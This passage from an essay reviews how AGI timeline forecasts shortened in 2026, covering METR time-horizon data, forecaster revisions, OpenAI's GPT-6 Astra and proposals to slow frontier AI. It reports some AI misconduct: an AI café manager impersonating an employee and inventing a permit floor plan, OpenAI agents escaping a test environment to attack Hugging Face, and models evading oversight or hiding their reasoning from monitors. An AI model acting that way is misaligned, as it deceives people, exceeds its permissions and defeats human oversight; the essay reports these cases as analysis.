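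Altman's claims about AGI became harder to check. In an interview for the *Big Technology Podcast*, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, and described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which some people think so and others don't (quoted in Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*). The interview took place by 22 December 2025, when its host published his own account, *I Spoke With Sam Altman* (Kantrowitz, 2025).

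In context, Altman was proposing to stop arguing about the term AGI, which he admitted "we never defined", though quoted alone the remark sounds like an announcement that OpenAI had built it. The remark is hard to reconcile with his statement in August that GPT-5 was not AGI because it couldn't keep learning after its release. He didn't say in the passage that OpenAI had solved this problem, so he seems to have relaxed the standard. According to Windows Central, he had already predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years and whoosh by with surprisingly little effect on society.

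Altman wanted to move on to superintelligence, which this time he defined as a system that could do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one using AI. That is a very high standard, because it requires that human judgment no longer add anything. A company could test the laboratory part by giving one laboratory to an AI and a similar one to a scientist with AI assistance, then comparing their results after a few years, but it is hard to see how anyone could run such a test for the presidency.

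## How forecasts shortened again in 2026

By the time Altman suggested that AGI had "whooshed by", many programmers were changing their minds about what AI could do. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the change to a magnitude-9 earthquake. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin uses him as the main example of a much wider reversal.

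Karpathy was talking about programming, and a programmer can be astonished by a tool without expecting AGI any sooner. But agents had become useful years earlier than he expected, and many of the cautious forecasts of late 2025 were based on similar doubts about them.

### What changed in two months

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was the model that changed most people's minds. Programmers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of them spent December telling people that they could finally leave an agent alone with a substantial project. Some posted whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

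Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed obstacles of 2025, such as models' inability to keep learning after release. The best explanation he had heard was that companies had used more data and computing power, and that models had come to make so few mistakes at each step that delegating work to them was worthwhile.

Steady progress can produce a sudden change of this kind. Suppose a job has 100 steps and takes a programmer eight hours. Instructing an agent and checking its work take her four hours, and if the agent fails, she has to do the whole job herself. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of these jobs, so delegating takes her about nine hours on average. At 99.5% per step, it will finish about 61%, and delegating takes her about seven hours. An improvement of half a percentage point per step is therefore enough to move her from ignoring agents to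 using them every day.

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research in April, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had been well above his expectations. Opus 4.6, and probably the newer Codex models, then exceeded the expectations he had already raised. The newer releases mattered to him because one surprisingly good model could be ordinary variation.

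### Time horizons, until the tasks ran short

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double its figure for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour figure means little. The underlying results are easier to interpret. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

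In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In February, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful for tasks that long. A month-long project can usually be divided among several people, unlike an hour of debugging, where each step depends on the one before. An AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the pieces. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works for many projects, horizons could grow much faster than the old trend.

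By July, according to Wiblin, horizons had been doubling every four months since the middle of 2024, and the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. METR had almost no tasks long enough to test them properly, so forecasters lost their best measure of progress. Cotra wrote that she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out fully automated AI research soon, and kept her estimate of a 10% chance that it would happen in 2026. Losing that trend is a fair reason to give up confidence in a late date, but it does little to justify confidence in an early one, because the missing measurements could also have shown a slowdown.

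Greenblatt tested agents on much larger tasks than METR's, including two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. A program he had written coordinated several agents, which did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects, though the code was poor and he sometimes had to restate their priorities.

Greenblatt chose projects whose results a computer can check easily. An agent can write tests for such a project, run them, fix whatever fails and start again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He had expected the 50% time horizon on this kind of work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought it was around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. The horizon at 90% reliability was still much shorter, and he expected it to be only hours or days even at the end of the year.

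### Revenue and mathematics

Customers were also spending far more. Wiblin put Anthropic's annualized revenue in May (one month's revenue times 12) at $47 billion. Over the previous five and a half months, it had grown at a pace that would multiply it by 85 if sustained for a year. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December, although much better chips were available. Old hardware doesn't normally get more expensive, so demand for AI was probably growing faster than the supply of chips.

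Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after the spring. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the company's annualized revenue in September at around $65 billion, 38% more than in May. At that pace, revenue would grow about 2.6-fold in a year. That is still extraordinary for a company of that size, and it makes the view that AI agents are useless very hard to hold. It is much weaker evidence of whether they can replace a researcher.

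The best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. Few people had expected such a large rise. But mathematics has clear answers and suits reinforcement learning unusually well, so forecasters who worry about messier work had less reason to shorten their forecasts than the size of the jump suggests.

### The new dates

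Most of the forecasters who had published longer timelines in 2025 moved back towards earlier dates within months.

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Greenblatt's chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% (August 2025) | About 26% (April 2026) |
| When full automation of AI research begins to seem plausible to Wiblin | 2029 or 2030 (January 2026) | 2028 (July 2026) |
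| Metaculus median for a general AI system | November 2033 (January 2026) | April 2030 (December 2026) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced Kokotajlo's new date on 2 April. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. In the LessWrong copy of the post, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group explains that agents had improved at coding faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. METR's trend had continued at a rapid pace, and Claude Code had reached revenue of $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. Both men also moved their AGI medians earlier, by about a year and a half.

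The group gave a little weight to some researchers inside AI companies still repeating their early predictions. It acknowledged that this deserved no more weight because many other researchers expected later dates.

In a LessWrong comment, Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median for the full automation of AI research, about two years earlier than in August 2025. A reader objected that the faster trend did not seem to justify so large a change. If 80% time horizons doubled every 125 days, models would manage month-long tasks in February 2029, only six months earlier than Greenblatt had calculated after GPT-5. Greenblatt answered that he also expected AI to speed up research more and doublings to start getting shorter sooner. An agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working with no obvious limit, so each doubling should be easier than the last. He thought this was already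 happening on software tasks that are easy to check.

He later added that his comment had been inaccurate and that, after thinking more carefully, he had moved his forecast slightly later. His April post gives early 2031 as the median for a somewhat easier milestone, the point at which an AI company would do better to fire all its AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Greenblatt warned that his numbers were not very stable and had shifted again in the week before he published them.

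In *Automating AI Research*, an essay of 4 May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Greenblatt gave nearly the same milestone less than half that chance by the same date. Both men had seen the same coding results, so those results can't settle how close AI is to doing research by itself.

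### A more cautious panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that many well-informed people were still far from sharing these views. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

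The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Combining the experts' answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their median without that assumption is somewhere in the late 2050s.

Definitions explain little of the gap between the panel and Kokotajlo, because his standard of matching top experts is harder to meet than the institute's. The panel had no published AGI date from 2025 for comparison, but it had come to expect AI to change society more. On a ten-point scale of that change, experts who answered in both years raised their forecast for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

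The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too low. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert thought models would not reach eight hours until 2030. Getting there from Mythos's score takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than eight months even at the 170 days per doubling that Greenblatt had assumed in 2025. The experts' forecast therefore implied that progress would slow sharply. They could still be right about AGI if METR's tasks leave out most of what makes jobs hard.

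On Metaculus, the median forecast for a general AI system had moved earlier, to September 2032, by mid-March. A copy of the listing made in early April gives August 2032, so most of the move to April 2030 came later in the year. Forecasts for the site's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, moved later instead. In June, the median was 23 June 2028, eight months later than in October 2025. About eight months had passed without a qualifying system, which could explain much of the change.

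### From August to November

The AI Futures Project had relied on time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, but by summer it wanted a replacement. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced two more methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, the preferred one, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

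They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that it would have to reach 20 for an Automated Coder:

log₂( (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) ) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of about May 2028. The current uplift is hard to know. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4 in April, while a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2 but probably missed the people who find AI most useful. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029. The growth rate matters as much, because a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's surveys, would bring Kokotajlo's date forward to late 2027.

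Kokotajlo got almost the same date from all three methods and took this as a reason for more confidence, though he had chosen the inputs to each himself. Overall, the group's forecasts moved only slightly earlier. The group estimated that events were unfolding at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and said its dates assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

Three months later the forecasts shortened sharply. METR had examined progress at Anthropic and estimated that it was about twice as fast as the company's historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

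All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than employ the world's best human team without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that milestone only a 50% chance before 2029.

That is a very large change to base on one investigation of one company. At the bottom of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

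Others shortened their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* on 18 November that Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. A year earlier, Patel's interviews had been the main source of the argument that AI needed a major breakthrough before it could do important jobs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher working for the US government, had written in March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends." By November he thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause.

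Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but grew less comfortable with what people inferred from them. The AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive work by the end of 2027. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research fairly soon, but doubt that the resulting AI would quickly master other fields, where data is slow and costly to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that question.

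Tadepalli also thought extra computing power for experiments might explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. A company with more chips can test more ideas without its researchers, human or artificial, getting any better. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but that finding doesn't cover compute used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, some of the speed-up will last only as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. His first objection is stronger, because it holds even if METR's numbers are right.

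### Which expectations of late 2025 failed

Greenblatt's assumption of one doubling every 170 days can be checked against later measurements. METR put the 80% time horizon at about 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at 186 minutes for the Mythos preview 274 days later:

log₂(186 / 25) ≈ 2.9 doublings, and 274 / 2.9 ≈ 95 days each

At 170 days per doubling, the 80% horizon in May would have been about 76 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates Mythos's gain, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks. If GPT-5's 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the doubling time was about 121 days. On either calculation, horizons grew much faster than Greenblatt expected.

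After GPT-5, he calculated that models' horizons would have to double every 96 days for them to manage month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Nine months later, horizons were doubling at a rate between that and the one he had thought most likely. For his original date of August 2029 to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about 208 days, close to what it was before 2025. That is possible, but the measurements up to May showed no sign of a slowdown.

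Greenblatt had also written that very fast progress might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and he lengthened his timeline partly because no model had come close. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate.

Later evidence also weakened two of the explanations for slower progress that Wiblin gave in January. He had argued that much of companies' progress came from longer and more expensive reasoning, and that hiring people would soon be cheaper. A Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks then found that the cost of a successful AI run had stayed at around 3% of the human cost as tasks got longer. The models were writing much more, mainly because they were doing bigger jobs. Wiblin withdrew most of the argument, and pointed out that a company could let a model think 30 times longer on something important and still pay no more than it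 would pay a person.

The other was the view that larger pretraining runs had stopped being worthwhile, which GPT-4.5 had made popular and GPT-5 had seemed to confirm. Anthropic apparently trained Mythos from scratch, reportedly with about five times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as its previous largest models. On the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, Mythos made about six months of progress in three months. Anthropic's next release, two months later, was back on the earlier trend, which fits a one-off gain from size better than a permanent acceleration. Two releases are very little evidence, but the pessimists about pretraining had not predicted even a one-off gain.

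Some expectations held up. Wiblin said in January that if agents became good at working alone, it would be because Anthropic had trained them for it, not because skill at mathematics had spread to everything else (80,000 Hours). Later results don't contradict that. Greenblatt's November 2025 prediction for Redwood Research, that AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027, also looks sensible. By August 2026 he privately estimated that AI had made AI research staff about 1.7 times as productive. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

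### Were the longer forecasts unreasonable?

A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out too slow. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 25% chance and it happens, that is hardly a mistake, because outcomes given that chance should happen a quarter of the time. It takes many forecasts to tell whether the forecaster used the evidence well.

Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 40% a year before then. If the errors were due to chance, some forecasts should have been too fast,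 yet almost the only people who were too optimistic were the heads of AI companies, and by Todd's reckoning only slightly. These results are not independent, since one unexpectedly good year for AI would make all of the forecasts too low at once, but they still suggest a shared mistake.

Todd thinks his was often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Greenblatt did something similar when he assumed 170 days per doubling, though he had measured 135 for 2025 so far. That was a defensible choice in August 2025, when there was only a year of faster progress to go on and good reason to think that part of it came from gains companies could make only once.

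It was harder to defend by the end of the year, after Opus 4.5 had come out. Kokotajlo had noticed the faster growth in time horizons but leaned towards treating it as temporary. Most of the change in the AI Futures Project's December model came from correcting real errors, and the group was right to correct them regardless of what the newest models could do. But the corrections lengthened the forecast while the new evidence supported shortening it, and the group gave that evidence too little weight. It reversed much of the change three months later.

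The people who thought GPT-5 had disproved "imminent" AGI were right if they meant that AGI would not arrive within a year of the launch, but those who meant that progress had plateaued were proved wrong within months.

### The case for longer timelines

The best reason to expect a long wait for AGI is still that most work is messy. In 2026, AI improved fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, and most jobs aren't like that. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-defined professional tasks, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were now AI models too. AI did far worse when it had to run something than when it was given a well-defined task.

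In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, the best models made about $10,000. The test's designers thought a good human player could make more than $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which tests models on a month's work in fields such as product management, Fable 5 completed every part of a task about 3% of the time.

Andon Labs put AI in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, the AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. But it also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The mistakes are better evidence of the AI's ability than the loss is, because a competent manager would not make them, while most new cafés fail under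 human managers too.

Wiblin judged that models had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at this kind of work. Nobody has measured whether they are improving at it faster or more slowly than at coding, which may be the most important gap in the evidence. Greenblatt's impression was that models' judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. When he tried to automate safety research, agents completed fairly large parts of straightforward projects. The biggest obstacle was that they made poor choices or misjudged bad work as good.

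It is also unclear how much automating AI research would speed it up. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, from September, Naam (2026) doubted that AI will improve itself ever faster. Wiblin gives two reasons for such doubts. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a company that replaced its whole staff with AI might only double its pace. Discoveries also get harder to make. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, but that such gains had only kept progress roughly constant.

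Because of these serious objections, Wiblin moved his own timeline by only about a year. He still saw a real chance of slower progress lasting into the mid-2030s, especially if AI companies can't get more chips, electricity and money after about 2030. But most of the objections concern what happens after AI becomes an excellent programmer, and in the autumn of 2025 many people had doubted that even this would happen so soon.

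## What OpenAI's leaders said about progress in 2026

OpenAI released models quickly in 2026, most of them with small increases in version number. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, six weeks after GPT-5.4. Goldman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that the leading companies' models were increasingly evolving through "continuous, incremental updates". Altman had expressed a similar preference in March 2024, when he told Lex Fridman that OpenAI did not want "shock updates to the world".

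OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) has the subtitle "A new class of intelligence for real work", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of only six weeks between releases. But OpenAI also listed jobs the model could do, such as debugging code, filling in spreadsheets and operating software until a task was finished. These claims are easier to check than Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, because a customer can give the model a spreadsheet and look at the result. According to The Decoder (2026), GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's and Google's best public models on key benchmarks but not on all of them, and OpenAI doubled the price for developers.

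### GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. OpenAI seems to have done much less to raise expectations than it did before GPT-5. Altman's boldest prediction, in October 2025, was that there was "a chance" of a great leap in science. OpenAI delayed the model for extra safety testing, then confirmed only days before the release that it was coming soon.

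At launch, OpenAI presented GPT-6 as the major advance that a new number implies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is headed "A new generation of intelligence", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap". This time the new number also reflected a much bigger training run. OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it was right.

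Brockman also went further on AGI than Altman had a year earlier. Altman had told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI because it could not keep learning after its release. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, said "I think it might be about this model", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Earlier in the year, The Decoder reported, he had said only that OpenAI's reasoning models had "line of sight" to AGI.

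Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company was not officially calling it that. But Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* attributes the claim to OpenAI. Brockman was partly responsible for the confusion, because he spoke as OpenAI's president at the end of an official briefing and could hardly expect reporters to treat his remarks as a private opinion.

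Whether he was right depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Three days after the launch, OpenAI published figures from its own research staff showing that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once. Most of that work came before Astra, so the figure isn't conclusive, but it suggests that "highly autonomous" is premature.

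OpenAI's main comparison with people was the slogan "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you", from *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. It is as sweeping as "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" and as easy to refute. Altman was more careful and compared Astra with other AI models. According to Tech2, he wrote on X that OpenAI believed Astra was the best in the world for computer use, professional work, science, coding and cybersecurity.

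Astra's measured results were far more impressive than GPT-5's. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a later version of the puzzles on which GPT-5 had done poorly), and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how far ahead of its rivals a model is, and they are weak evidence of how well it handles messy work. Axios said it was still unclear how well Astra could do advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

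In 2025 Altman had described GPT-5's limits as things the model couldn't do. With Astra, OpenAI mostly stressed the limits of its own ability to control the model. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. At first it gave only selected organizations access. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight.

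The reception was quite different from GPT-5's. Much of the argument in launch week was about whether OpenAI could supervise the model, and few people seem to have complained that the advance was too small. Zvi Mowshowitz called the situation "alarming" in Don't Worry About the Vase's *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Jakub Pachocki's essay of the same name. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents the launch as an attempt to recover from an embarrassing incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most people could not yet try Astra, though, so these first reactions are weak evidence of how good it was.

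### The research intern

OpenAI had set a goal of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had met this goal. It defined a research intern as a system that does well-defined research under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

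Most of its evidence was about how much researchers used AI agents:

- By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.
- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. The top tenth used more than $7,000.
- Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting, though it also had much more computing power than before.
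- One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because so few came.

None of these figures shows that an agent can do an intern's job. An agent that runs all day without producing anything useful still adds a full workday to the first figure. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

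OpenAI's more relevant evidence was that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But another AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. The only figure it gave in the text for a specific task length was the rate of human intervention on jobs of four to eight hours, well short of "a few days".

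Pachocki had also said in October 2025 that the interns should "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. On this, OpenAI cited an impression that many of its staff shared, and warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its usage figures. To see why, take an invented example in which a project requires five hours of writing code and five of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half hours, so the researcher is less than twice as fast. Deciding then takes 91% of her time, and planning was the kind of work that OpenAI's researchers handed over least.

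Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, but OpenAI probably did reach the goal as it had defined it. The definition was modest, since it leaves a person in charge, and by July the best models were often completing tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours.

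OpenAI's second goal is still an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company wrote in September that it was making "strong progress" towards it. However, its description of that researcher has become less ambitious. In October 2025 Pachocki wanted a "fully automated" researcher that could complete larger projects by itself. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing one that would "work under human supervision", and between those dates it had described the goal in even weaker terms.

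### A plan, and reasons to slow down

That weaker version comes from *Built for broad benefit*, a plan published on 8 June. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working with human researchers. A third of the research might count as a significant fraction, and "may" allows for none. They may have softened the goal because they doubted that OpenAI would reach it, or because they no longer wanted to advertise research without people. The plan supports the second explanation, since they called entirely automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous.

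The automated researcher was the first of three goals. The second was to speed up the economy and science while sharing the gains widely, and the third was to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Ten months earlier, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". In the third goal, AGI was something like a product, which OpenAI could distribute even if people disagreed about whether AGI had been achieved.

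Recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI with little human help, had now taken over the role AGI used to play. On 6 September, when OpenAI published two pieces about it, the developer Simon Willison introduced them to his readers and wrote, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison 2026). Recursive self-improvement is a better term for forecasting than AGI, because a company can at least measure how much of its research is done by AI.

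In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he had a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If development stayed on course, he thought AI systems' abilities would probably jump at least as much over the next few years as they had over the previous three. Yet he wanted the industry to be ready to slow down. He wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

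Pachocki's main worry was that OpenAI was losing its best way of checking on its models, which is to read the reasoning they write before they answer. Models increasingly mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any down. These changes are partly effects of the progress OpenAI had been aiming for.

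In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) saw a contradiction, because Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. The two positions are in tension, but they can be reconciled if companies slow down only when safety methods fall behind. It is unclear who would decide when that has happened.

In September, Altman also backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), and told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The June plan had already proposed an international organization that could coordinate such action.

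OpenAI's own records show how hard it is to slow down. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted Astra further, and the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of this training was almost unchanged.

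### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reprints their argument that alignment alone would not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

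They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. It shows how well a pretrained model predicts text, before any post-training:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of word fragments in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures this on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss, the logarithm of perplexity, of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began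 to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

So a fairly small change in perplexity can accompany an enormous change in what models do. But OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and it still has room to show improvement, unlike ordinary benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it a good candidate for one measure among several.

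Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

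OpenAI's older models illustrate the first drawback well. The capability scores are from Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, the expensive and disappointing model released in February 2025, but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have missed most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o, which came mainly from post-training. Kaplan added that each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

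Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue despite such a limit. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put all their effort into post-training. Kaplan's objection is therefore a good reason to use other measures alongside perplexity, such as the two he suggested: how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

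### When they expect superintelligence

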